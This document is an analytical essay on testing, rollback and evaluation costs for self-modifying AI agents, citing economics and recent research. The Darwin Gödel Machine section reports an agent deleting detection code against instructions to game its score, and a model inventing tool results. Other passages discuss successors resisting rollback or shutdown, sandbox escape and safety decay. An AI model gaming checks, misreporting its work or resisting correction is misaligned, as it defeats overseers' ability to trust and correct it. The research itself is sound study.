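An agent might not need hundreds of thousands of trials to check for a rare fault if it could undo a change that turned out badly. Software companies often release a new version after modest testing and return to the old one if something breaks. The earlier calculations were based on the assumption that the chess robot could not undo whatever it installed.

Suppose instead that the robot installs an untested routine, plays ten games, and rolls back to the stored earlier version if it loses all ten. A routine that can never win then sets it back about 5 wins instead of 10,000. With one good candidate in ten, installing an untested routine is worth 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 5, or about 95 wins, compared with 81 for the trial with a false pass rate of 0.001. But if more than about one rollback in 600 fails, the trial is the better choice, leaving aside the resources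 it uses. If more than about one in 90 fails, installing an untested routine is worse than leaving the program alone.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists studied irreversible choices in the 1970s, with developing wild land as a leading example. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for delaying an irreversible step. OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that could become farmland. If the owner keeps the forest, they can still clear it after learning what its plants are worth, but clearing it now can't be undone. The quasi-option value is the amount by which waiting to learn beats the best choice the owner could make today.

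The result holds for an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to install a routine. According to Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, later economists disagreed about how widely it holds when one can invest a little at a time. Irreversibility lowers the value of acting now, but acting now may still be best. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected the misreading that one should never do anything irreversible.

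Suppose a modification has a 0.6 probability of giving an agent 10 units of utility in each of ten periods, and otherwise takes away 10 units in each. Using the modification for one period, in the agent or in a copy, reveals whether it is beneficial or harmful.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt, with no way back | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 |
| Try it on a copy for one period, then decide | 0.6 × 90 = 54, less the trial's cost |
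| Adopt, with a rollback that always works | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56 |

The quasi-option value is 54 − 20 = 34, which is also the most that an agent should give up to run the trial if it cannot undo the change.

A certain rollback makes adoption slightly better than even a free trial, because the agent doesn't have to wait for the benefits. The difference of 2 is what it expects to gain in the first period. If a rollback works only with probability *r*, a bad change sometimes costs 100 instead of 10, and adoption is worth

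56 − 36(1 − *r*)

This is more than 54 only if *r* is above about 94%. If running the trial lowers the 54 by 10, the threshold falls to about 67%. The threshold rises with a longer future, because the agent still gains only 2 by starting at once but loses more if it can't go back. Over 100 periods, rollback would have to work about 99.5% of the time for adopting at once to beat a free trial. If the modification is no more likely to be good than bad, adopting at once can't beat a free trial, however reliable the rollback is.

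An agent can also try a change first and keep the ability to roll it back. If the trial lets through one in ten bad changes, trying the change first is worth 50.4 without rollback and 53.6 with rollback that is certain to work. Rollback adds only 3.2 in this case, compared with 36 when there is no trial, so it matters most to agents with poor tests.

With a good sandbox, an agent can run copies to learn what a change does without installing it. Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that a biologist can study a forest's plants without anyone clearing it, whereas an oil company may have to drill to find out whether a site holds oil. An agent that can't run copies is in the oil company's position, because it has to install a change to learn what the change does. When acting is the only way to get the information, the case for acting is stronger, at least on a small scale.

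### Getting the old version back

If the robot edits the program it is running and the program halts, nothing is left running to restore the old version. Turchin added that a program can't reliably avoid editing the lines it is executing, because any information it has about its own position is immediately out of date. The robot could edit a copy and restart, but the new version might fail to start. Engineers guard against this with a watchdog, a separate circuit that restarts a machine if its program stops sending a regular signal, and that can load the old software during the restart. A watchdog can't detect a new version that keeps sending the signal but plays chess badly.

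The robot could instead start the new version on a second machine and keep the original running to judge it. Turchin described a trade-off between the risk of halting and the risk of rebellion, since the new version might resist being switched off and the original might refuse to be replaced by a better one. He thought a second agent was the only way to avoid the risk of halting. That claim seems too strong for a change to a search routine, where a restart with a watchdog would probably be enough. A new learning method is a harder case, because it gives the robot more reason to keep the original running but also makes conflict between the two versions more likely.

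An undo can also fail because the agent didn't save the information needed to reverse the change. If an agent changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new setting doesn't show what the old one was. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 600 tasks in which it had to modify the software around an AI agent, including settings, tools and files, and write a procedure for undoing each change. The model produced 478 changes that improved the agent, but only 281 (59%) had an undo that worked reliably from a range of starting states. The 59% isn't directly comparable with the 94% threshold because it measures the share of changes with a reliable undo, not the share of rollbacks that succeed. Most of the failures occurred because the model had to write its undos in a simple language with no commands for restoring things such as files. With a richer language, an algorithm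 that had access to the full earlier state found a working undo for 191 of the 197 failures.

Saving the whole old version is simpler than writing a new change to reverse a bad one. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated airline customer-service agent. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's instructions returned its results to what they had been, within the normal variation between runs. When the system instead wrote new instructions to reverse a change, about 16% of tasks came out differently, beyond that variation. Wang and Qi also pointed out that a newly written reversal has to pass the same test that the bad change passed. Their platform therefore lets a change go ahead without human approval only if it has saved the old version and measured the test's reliability.

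Restoring the previous version doesn't always undo a bad change. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an agent that checks its permissions before every protected action, then starts storing the answer to save time and reusing it until a version number changes. This change passes every test, but if the service later introduces permissions that somebody can withdraw without changing that number, the agent will act without authority. Later versions built on this one inherit the fault. The proposed remedy is to search the stored versions for one that passes the current tests, and to pause the agent if none does.

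### A successor that will not go back

Even an intact backup doesn't help if the successor controls it and has a reason not to restore it. A successor with altered goals would have such a reason, even if the AI had edited itself instead of building a second machine. In a reply to readers, Salib granted that an AI might predict a shift in its goals just before it happened and stop in time, but he doubted that it could unless it could already interpret its own parameters.

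The robot could have an unaltered controller decide whether to undo the change. The controller could be an unmodified copy of the robot or a fixed program like GOLEM's. This works only while the modified robot can neither overpower the controller nor hide its values from it.

Rollback is therefore likely to be least reliable for some of the most harmful changes, and an agent that estimated *r* from ordinary faults would overestimate it. Suppose that nine in ten bad changes are ordinary faults, which rollback repairs 99% of the time, and the tenth alters the agent's goals, which rollback repairs only half the time. The true value of *r* is then about 94.1%, just under the threshold in the worked example, but an agent that considered only ordinary faults would estimate 99%.

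### Effects that outlast the change

A rollback restores the agent's program but doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as paying out a refund. Wang and Qi measured the "blast radius" of a change, meaning the share of tasks whose outcome it alters while it is in use. Three changes that had passed the verifier altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks, beyond normal variation. Some of these tasks went from failure to success and others from success to failure.

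In the worked example, adopting the change with guaranteed rollback was worth only 2 more than a free trial. If one period with a bad change also does lasting damage worth *D*, adoption is worth 56 − 0.4*D*, and its advantage disappears once *D* reaches 5, which is half of what the agent loses in a single bad period.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, notes that restoring earlier software has limits for machines that move and touch things, because "Rollback cannot undo damage". It also describes a stricter standard that Moldovan and Abbeel proposed in 2012, under which an agent explores only while it can return to a home state with some chosen probability. The chess robot could come close to meeting this standard by first trying a new routine in games where the result didn't matter, but a robot that handles glass has fewer such opportunities.

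### The success-story algorithm

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and others built learning programs that relied on rollback instead of trials on copies. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, described the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Before the learner changes its policy, it saves the parts it is about to overwrite on a stack, where the latest entry is the first to come off. The stack also records the time and the total reward when each batch of changes began.
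2. At intervals, the learner works out its average reward per unit of time since the latest batch began. It compares this with the average since the batch before, or since the start of its life if there was none.
3. If the later average is not higher, it restores the saved parts and repeats the comparison for the next batch down. It stops when a batch passes or the stack is empty.

Suppose the chess robot wins 500 games in each of its first two years, then makes change A and wins 560 the next year, then makes change B and wins 540 the year after. It undoes B because its average since B, 540 wins a year, is lower than its average since A, 550. It keeps A because its average since A is higher than its lifetime average, 525.

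This method credits change A with everything that happened after it, including the benefits of later changes that it made possible. It also includes all elapsed time in its measurements, so the time the robot spends on learning and testing counts against its changes.

In one experiment, a program had to reach a series of increasingly distant goals in a maze. It needed 873,000 steps in total with the undo rule and 1.82 million without it. With the rule, it kept only about 6% of its changes. After it found the fifth goal, its changes had made it too specialised for that goal, and undoing some of them helped it find the sixth. In another experiment, about 200 of some 500,000 changes survived.

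The algorithm depends on a fairly regular environment, in which changes that have sped up reward so far will stay useful and some changes lead to lasting gains. If reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, no change can survive. Schmidhuber and colleagues accepted that the method makes little sense in such "unfriendly" environments.

Each change also gets only one evaluation, since the learner has one life and can't replay it. In the chess example, the gap between 560 wins and 540 could easily be luck. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, wrote that a learner can learn to extend its evaluations until the results are reliable. But even with more games, the robot might undo a good change if it met stronger opponents in its fourth year. A trial that runs modified and unmodified copies against the same opponents avoids this mistake.

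The learner must also keep running after a bad change, with its stack intact. In one version of the program, the policy helps determine when the next evaluation happens, and the evaluation waits until a certain number of rewards have arrived. A change that nearly stopped the rewards could therefore delay its own removal for a very long time.

### Experiments that end the agent

An agent that experiments thoroughly enough can't count on surviving. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied "asymptotically optimal" agents. In any computable environment, such an agent's expected reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. They proved that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning it loses any recurring opportunity to bring about its own destruction.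 The theorem assumes that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward for ever.

The proof relies on such an agent having to keep trying things that have always gone badly. Suppose it has done something a hundred times, always with bad results. Its environment could still be one in which the next attempt brings maximal reward for ever. To be optimal in that environment too, it has to try again. The same reasoning applies after every failure, so it tries everything infinitely often. If each attempt at something dangerous has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and the chance keeps falling towards zero with further attempts. A self-modifying agent of this kind would therefore have to go on installing routines that it had every reason to think fatal.

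An agent that maximises expected utility, like the chess robot, doesn't have to do this. Cohen and colleagues gave the example of an agent that can take a reward of 0.5 at every step or try an alternative. The alternative may never give a reward, or it may give 1 at every step from some unknown time onwards. At the start, trying it once is worth about 0.59 on a scale where the safe option is worth 0.5, so the agent should try it. After an attempt at step 100 has failed, another is worth less than 0.46, and the agent should give up for good, even though the alternative may really be better. The theorem doesn't show that every self-modifying agent will destroy itself, only that an agent that is cautious in a dangerous world has to risk missing better options.

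A sandbox reduces that loss, because the agent can try a probably fatal routine on a copy and lose only the copy. The agent can also reset the sandbox to undo a mistake, which it can't do with mistakes in the world. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), learning programs that could return their simulated environment to an earlier state had over 99% fewer catastrophic failures and illegal actions. The paper left real-world equivalents to future work.

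This weakens the theorem only for harms that stay inside the sandbox. An agent that never tried anything outside the sandbox would not be asymptotically optimal, since an action can have different results in a simulation and in the world. If the agent adopts changes that pass in the sandbox, it is exposed to any harm the simulation left out. The copy might also escape, damage hardware it shares with the agent, or mislead whoever reads its results.

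Running more copies increases these risks. If each trial has one chance in 100,000 of doing irreversible harm outside the sandbox, an agent that runs a thousand trials has about a 1% risk of doing such harm. If copies let it test a million variants, its chance of avoiding such harm is about one in 22,000.

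## Whether a short test predicts a long future

Sotala relied on extended tests of copies to reveal a modification's long-term problems, but he didn't say how long the tests would have to be.

The answer depends partly on how long the agent will use the change. If the chess robot will use a search routine for 20 years, a week's trial causes little delay, but a fault that the trial missed has much longer to appear and can do far more damage.

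### A fault that arrives late

Suppose a modification has a fault with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring at each step the agent takes. A test of 1,000 steps misses it about 90% of the time. Over 100,000 steps of use, the fault is almost certain to occur.

The agent can make up for short tests by running more copies. Thirty copies that run for 1,000 steps each will together miss the fault about 5% of the time, the same as one copy that runs for 30,000 steps. This works because the fault is equally likely at every step, so only the total number of steps matters.

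Other faults need time to develop. A program might slowly use up its memory, for example. Suppose the fault cannot appear until a copy has run for 10,000 steps without a break, and then strikes at the same rate as before. No number of 1,000-step tests will reveal it:

| Test | Chance of missing a fault that can strike at once | Chance of missing a fault that needs 10,000 steps to develop |
|---|---|---|
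| One copy, 1,000 steps | 90% | 100% |
| Thirty copies, 1,000 steps each | 5% | 100% |
| One copy, 30,000 steps | 5% | 14% |

In 2015, the US aviation regulator warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all AC power if its electrical system had been on continuously for 248 days, because a counter in the generator control units would overflow. Testing a thousand aircraft for a month each would not have exposed this, although an engineer who suspected the fault could have tested for it by starting the counter near its limit. The immediate remedy was to turn the power off and on again periodically. An agent could similarly restart a modified program before it has run for longer than any tested copy. That doesn't help if the fault builds up in something that survives the restart, such as the agent's stored memories.

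A longer horizon also turns some acceptable changes into bad ones, and a short test is likely to pass them. An agent that will use the faulty modification for only 1,000 steps has a 10% chance of encountering the fault, which may be acceptable if the gain is large, but an agent that will use it for 100,000 steps should probably decline it.

The amount of testing an agent needs also grows with its horizon if it wants to keep its lifetime risk the same. When the horizon doubles, the fault rate it can tolerate halves, and by the rule of three it needs twice as many steps of testing. The benefits of a good change double too, so the test may still be worth running, but a long future doesn't make the amount of testing negligible.

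### When a simulation can outrun the world

If the agent's world is a program, the agent may not have to wait years for the result. At half a minute a game, one processor could run all 20,000 games of the chess robot's career in a week. A single copy could play them in sequence, so the test could find faults that develop only after thousands of games. It would still miss anything that depends on the calendar or on how human opponents change their play over 20 years.

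Adding processors speeds up a simulation only to the extent that they can share its work. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, under which a program runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast on *n* processors as on one, where *f* is the fraction of the work they can share. If they can share 95% of the work, no number of processors will make the program more than 20 times as fast. When each event in a simulation depends on the one before, the processors can share little of the work, and the agent needs a faster processor.

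Some trials have to wait for real events. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, cite clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems as settings where people are part of the environment and accurate simulators are hard to build. An agent that changes how it treats patients has to wait five years to learn the five-year outcomes, however many patients it treats at once.

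### Judging a new policy by old records

An agent that can't simulate the future or wait for it might use its records instead, as GOLEM's predictors do. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, call a version of this problem off-policy evaluation. They use data from an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do.

The simplest method weights each record by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to take the recorded actions. Suppose the old policy tossed a coin at each step to choose between two actions, and the new policy always chooses the first. About one ten-step record in 1,000 matches what the new policy would have done, and the rest get a weight of zero. With 30-step records, about one in a billion matches.

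Jiang and Xie show that, in general, the number of records this method needs can grow as *C*<sup>*H*</sup>, where *H* is the number of steps and *C* is the largest factor by which the new policy is more likely than the old one to choose any action. In the coin example, *C* is 2. They call this exponential growth the "curse of horizon". According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), no method can avoid it without further assumptions when the number of possible states is large.

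An agent can avoid this by keeping the new policy close to the old one. If *C* is at most 1 + 1/*H*, then *C*<sup>*H*</sup> stays below 2.72 for any horizon. Over 100 steps, a policy meets this condition if it is at most 1% more likely than the old one to choose any action. If it is 10% more likely, *C*<sup>*H*</sup> can reach nearly 14,000. An agent can therefore judge small changes from its records much more easily than large ones, although a long series of small changes will eventually take its policy far from the one that produced those records.

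The agent can also make use of the fact that different sequences of actions often lead to the same state. If the coin-tossing agent is in the same situation at every step, it only has to learn what each of its two actions does, and it has many examples of both. For this to work in general, Jiang and Xie require three things:

- The recorded state includes everything that affects what happens next.
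- The old data cover the states and actions that the new policy would encounter.
- The agent's way of estimating values is flexible enough to represent every intermediate estimate in the calculation.

Under suitable conditions, methods of this kind need far fewer records. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) describes one for which the number of records needed grows with the cube of the horizon. If the total reward has a fixed ceiling, as in a game with a single reward at the end, the number grows only in direct proportion to the horizon. But Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that some popular methods of this kind are not always more precise than simple weighting over a finite horizon.

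A late fault in a modified program will usually break these conditions. The old program's records contain no example of the new program running out of memory after 10,000 steps. If they also leave out how long the program had been running, the agent cannot learn from them that running time matters.

### How a small error can grow

An agent that modifies itself repeatedly must also consider the changes its successors will make. Everitt and colleagues showed that a perfect optimiser can modify itself in this way without harming its original goal. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect.

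They used the same model, in which the agent names its next policy each time it acts. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of γ, total discounted future utility is at most 1/(1 − γ). The agent can adopt any policy at any time, and nobody outside corrects it. Changing policy has no direct effect on the world or on the agent's utility.

Tětek and colleagues considered four imperfections and worked out how much value each could cost from step *t* onwards, measured afresh from that step:

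| Imperfect part | The agent's error | Most it can lose from step *t* onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | It accepts a choice worth up to ε less than the best | ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ) |
| Utility function | It misjudges the utility of each step by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) |
| Beliefs | Its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) |
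| Discounting | It discounts the future too steeply | An amount that depends on the two discount factors |

Only the first limit grows with time, because the agent discounts future losses. When the agent evaluates a loss of δ at step *t* from the start, discounting reduces it to γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>δ. The agent tolerates a discounted loss of up to ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>.

With γ = 0.99, the future is worth at most 100, so an agent with ε = 1 starts within 1% of the best possible result. After 100 steps, however, it could be losing 2.7 of the 100 units its remaining future could be worth, after 300 steps about 20, and after roughly 460 steps all of them. Reducing ε to 0.01 delays this total loss by only another 460 steps or so.

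To show that an agent could do this badly, Tětek and colleagues constructed a series of policies that each install the next. The policies choose the good action until a certain step, about 460 with the numbers above, and the bad action forever after. A 400-step test at the start would therefore not reveal the fault. The exponential growth is in the value of the future the agent is about to lose, which rises as the switch gets closer because that future is discounted less.

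An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge doesn't deteriorate in this way, because it never adopts a successor that it expects to do worse, and its knowledge stays nearly correct. With γ = 0.99, an error of one in a thousand in its beliefs could still make it lose up to 18 of the 100 units, though the true maximum may be as little as half that. The limit of 18 is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1.

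Discounting is essential to the result. The agent has lost at most ε by its own scoring at the start, so it has no reason to object. The collapse matters to someone who values later steps for their own sake and perhaps made the agent discount them only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Lighter discounting slows the decline. An agent that starts within 1% of the best result takes about 4,600 steps to reach a total loss with γ = 0.999, compared with about 460 with γ = 0.99.

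The chess robot doesn't discount, so it counts a win in year 20 as much as a win tomorrow. Tětek and colleagues left the undiscounted case with a finite horizon to future work, but the same reasoning suggests that the robot's expected loss would never exceed ε. But before adopting a routine, the robot would have to estimate the results of its whole career to within ε, and a short test may not give it enough information to do that.

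### Testing every change

In this model, testing each successor would stop the decline if the test ensured that every new policy came within ε of the best available from the moment it took over. The loss could then never exceed ε. Even a short test would help, because an agent that ran a copy 100 steps into the future before each change would discover the coming collapse at about step 360 and could choose a different successor. The copy would have to start from the agent's present state, including its clock, because a copy that started from the beginning would behave perfectly.

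The agent also needs a fixed standard, such as the original version's score, because small losses from one version to the next can add up, as they could in Stockfish.

The testing procedure must also remain in place as the agent changes. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite its whole policy, so one version could install another that no longer tests anything. They also doubt that knowing about its own imperfection would help an agent, since the same errors would affect its reasoning about that imperfection.

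*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) illustrates what can happen when a test changes along with the system it measures. Song, Cai and Zhao repeatedly trained code-writing models on programs the models had written. They compared no review, fixed outside checks such as whether a program compiled, and review by the model being trained. The models got worse at programming under all three. The fixed checks kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer. In the clearest failure of self-review, the model gave its own programs higher and higher scores while its results on outside tests fell.

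The main experiments show that a check at every round isn't enough if it measures the wrong thing or deteriorates along with the model. They used a small model from 2023, so the decline may not occur in stronger models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a related problem in which systems drift in ways that their own criteria don't capture and only an outside observer can detect.

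### Experiments on agents that keep changing

Researchers have recently begun to track AI agents over many rounds of self-modification. Most of these experiments measure whether an agent still refuses harmful requests or avoids unsafe actions. The agents were usually improving at some other task, so the results show what can happen to a property that nobody tests when deciding which changes to keep.

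*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied changes to agents' weights, memories, tools and workflows. In one experiment, language models trained themselves for 200 steps on coding problems they had invented. Safety measurements every ten steps showed a gradual decline. A short test might have detected this trend, but it would have understated how much safety the models eventually lost.

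In a second experiment, a customer-service agent stored its past conversations and customers' ratings, and used them to decide what to do next. Over 100 simulated rounds, its safety was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable request for a refund and received a high rating, and so learned to associate refunds with good ratings. This agent would have passed a 50-round trial. Running many trials in parallel might have revealed the problem, however, because a particular customer triggered it, and some copies of the agent could have met a similar customer earlier.

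Tools can also fail when an agent reuses them. In 25 test cases, Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar but risky one, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite system files. The agents acted unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time, averaged across eight models, either because the tool they had made was insecure or because they used it carelessly. Success on the first task is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe to keep.

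The remedies Shao and colleagues tried were only partly effective. After a coding agent built up memory over three rounds, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. When they told the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules, the rate recovered only to 66.9%.

Other declines appear early. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories gathered only from harmless tasks, without changing the models' weights. In one web-browsing test, the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, it rose only to 38%, so the content of the memories was probably responsible. In household tasks, safety fell sharply at first and did not recover, and it fell further in some runs of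 more than 800 steps. A short test could have detected the initial fall, but only if it included harmful requests as well as the ordinary tasks the agent was learning.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, ran agents through 25 sequences of 21 tasks, clearing everything between tasks except a library of saved skills. Nine tasks in each sequence were malicious, and the last three were harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of them caused harm in the new session. In 15 combinations, learning also made the agent better at harmless tasks, so a test of usefulness alone could have favoured a dangerous method. Checking each change can prevent much of this harm.

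Mao and colleagues then added one check when the agent saved a skill and another when it retrieved one. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0% on the agent they used to test these checks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise recommends checking both when an agent changes and when it reuses what it has stored, because a series of choices that are each acceptable can add up to drift. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats as an open question whether any such process can stay safe over many cycles without human input.

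Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested more directly whether a trial before adoption predicts later results. Their agents learned from simulated trading tasks and had five opportunities to update their memories or skills. After each opportunity, the researchers froze a copy of what the agent had stored and tested it on unseen tasks. The agents' own validation of proposed skills agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. Stricter rules for accepting updates halved the rate of harmful ones, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but also caused the agents to miss improvements 16.5% of the time. The rules helped mainly by accepting fewer updates, and did not make the validation better at predicting which ones would work.

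Some large losses also did not show in the averages. Lin and colleagues taught agents one skill, gave them three unrelated tasks to learn from, and tested the first skill again. With one learning method, performance on the first skill fell in 20.8% of runs, slightly less often than for an agent that never updated itself, whose results varied by chance. But in the worst tenth of runs, the average loss was 12.7 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 7.5 for the agent that never updated. An agent that tried this method once or twice could easily miss these larger losses, even though each run involved only five updates.

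## What self-improving programs spend on testing

Several programs now rewrite their own code and select new versions by testing them, and their developers have published some of the costs. These programs show what a trial costs today and how reliable the result is. They provide no evidence about whether an agent would choose to modify itself, because people built them to do so.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

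Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, described a program that replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, such as the tools the model can use and the instructions it receives. The agent can edit the surrounding code but not the model. A run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, works as follows:

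1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains only the starting agent. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent studies the log of a task it failed and proposes one general improvement to itself.
3. The parent adds the improvement to a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
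5. An agent that passes attempts 50 more tasks. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts another 140.
6. The system adds every working agent to the archive, including those that score worse than their parents.

The best of 80 new agents solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were the kind a human engineer might make, such as letting the agent replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, or having it make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

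The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Copying an agent's code costs practically nothing, which supports the claim that copies are cheap to make, but running a copy on 60 tasks costs about $350. About 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code. Testing those 41 on 60 tasks each would cost some $14,000, nearly two-thirds of the total, not counting the longer tests for the leaders. The system discarded the other agents after ten tasks, which saved up to $11,000.

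The price also depends heavily on the tasks and the model. On Polyglot, where a cheaper model solved the exercises, a 60-task test cost about $5.

### An archive instead of a verdict

If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so luck alone could easily make a useless change look like a good one. To confirm a 5-point gain at the error rates used earlier for chess, the system would need about 1,200 tasks for each version if the tasks were independent. That is more than SWE-bench's 500 verified tasks, and at nearly $6 a task, checking a single change would cost about $14,000. Testing both versions on the same tasks would somewhat reduce the number needed.

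The Darwin Gödel Machine can use rough scores because it rarely has to determine whether a new agent is better than its parent. The new agent joins the archive beside its parent instead of replacing it, so a bad change wastes only a test and perhaps a few later attempts to build on it. Zhang and colleagues tested the archive's effect by removing it, so that each version had to build on the latest working one. The best score was 23.0% without the archive, and 39.7% when they kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

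Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected them. An agent with a single body or a single job can't copy this method of keeping lower-scoring versions so easily, because it eventually has to choose which version will act. The chess robot could keep an archive of search routines, but it would still need an accurate test before using one of them for 20 years of games.

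Selecting the best of many rough scores also exaggerates the gain. On the small set of Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The same agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark, which reduces the apparent gain by nearly a third. Luck probably explains part of the difference, and some of the changes may have suited the tasks in the smaller set.

The remaining gain was real, and some of it carried over to other work. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. The SWE-bench agent also kept its advantage with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of tasks compared with the starting agent's 19.0%. Zhang and colleagues reported that the Polyglot improvements carried over to other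 models too, but those gains were only a little over one percentage point, or about three of the benchmark's 225 exercises, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

### A perfect score without the work

Testing an agent on more tasks does not help if it raises its score by interfering with the measurement. Zhang and colleagues found a clear case in a separate experiment on false reports of tool use. When its input was very long, Claude sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as plain text, without running the command. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when none had run.

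To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the program put special markers in its log whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and received a score from 0 to 2. Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached 1.67 by improving the records of tool use and trying ways to remove invented results. Another reached 2.0 after two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector could no longer identify imitated calls.

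Any rule that picks the highest score would install the second agent. Testing on a thousand more tasks would not remove its advantage, because every task would use the same disabled detector. For this kind of change, the false pass rate is close to 100% however many trials the system runs.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents and noted that such gaming was more common when the code was visible. They found this case by looking at what the agent had changed. In the main experiments, the prompt for proposing improvements included the benchmark's private tests. Zhang and colleagues also inspected the logs and modifications from those experiments and found no sign that agents had memorised the answers. The $22,000 doesn't include the time people spent on these inspections, although the accuracy of the results depends on them.

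### Other ways to screen a change

Other programs differ in what they change and how they judge it:

| Program | What changes | How the program judges a change |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) | The agent's own code | Benchmark score, cost and speed |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | A program for a problem that a person sets | A scoring program, usually written by the user |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) | The agent's own code | The performance of the agent's descendants |
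| Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) | The agent's own code | Comparison of several agents on the same task |
| Dream-RSI (2026) | The policy for choosing what to try next | Replays of earlier searches |

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) scores versions on cost and speed as well as benchmark performance, so a version that solves the same tasks for less money can win, which also makes later trials cheaper. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best version so far makes each new change, and a separate step verifies it. Zhang and colleagues obtained the 39.7% when they tried to reproduce this approach in their own system by always choosing the highest scorer. The result suggests that the approach works but abandons some promising versions too early.

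Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program and an automatic evaluator to score the results. It doesn't rewrite itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to software for computing on encrypted data. The system compiles and scores each candidate, then keeps only correct programs that rank highly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) uses the same method to search for mathematical constructions. The method therefore works in very different fields, but each needs its own evaluator.

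Writing the evaluator can take much longer than running it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Once they have a good evaluator, each further trial may take very little time or compute, but a mind would need a new evaluator before it could test a new kind of change on itself.

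AlphaEvolve can still contribute to self-improvement indirectly. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a faster matrix routine, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by about 1%. This kind of change is easy to check.

### Scores and descendants

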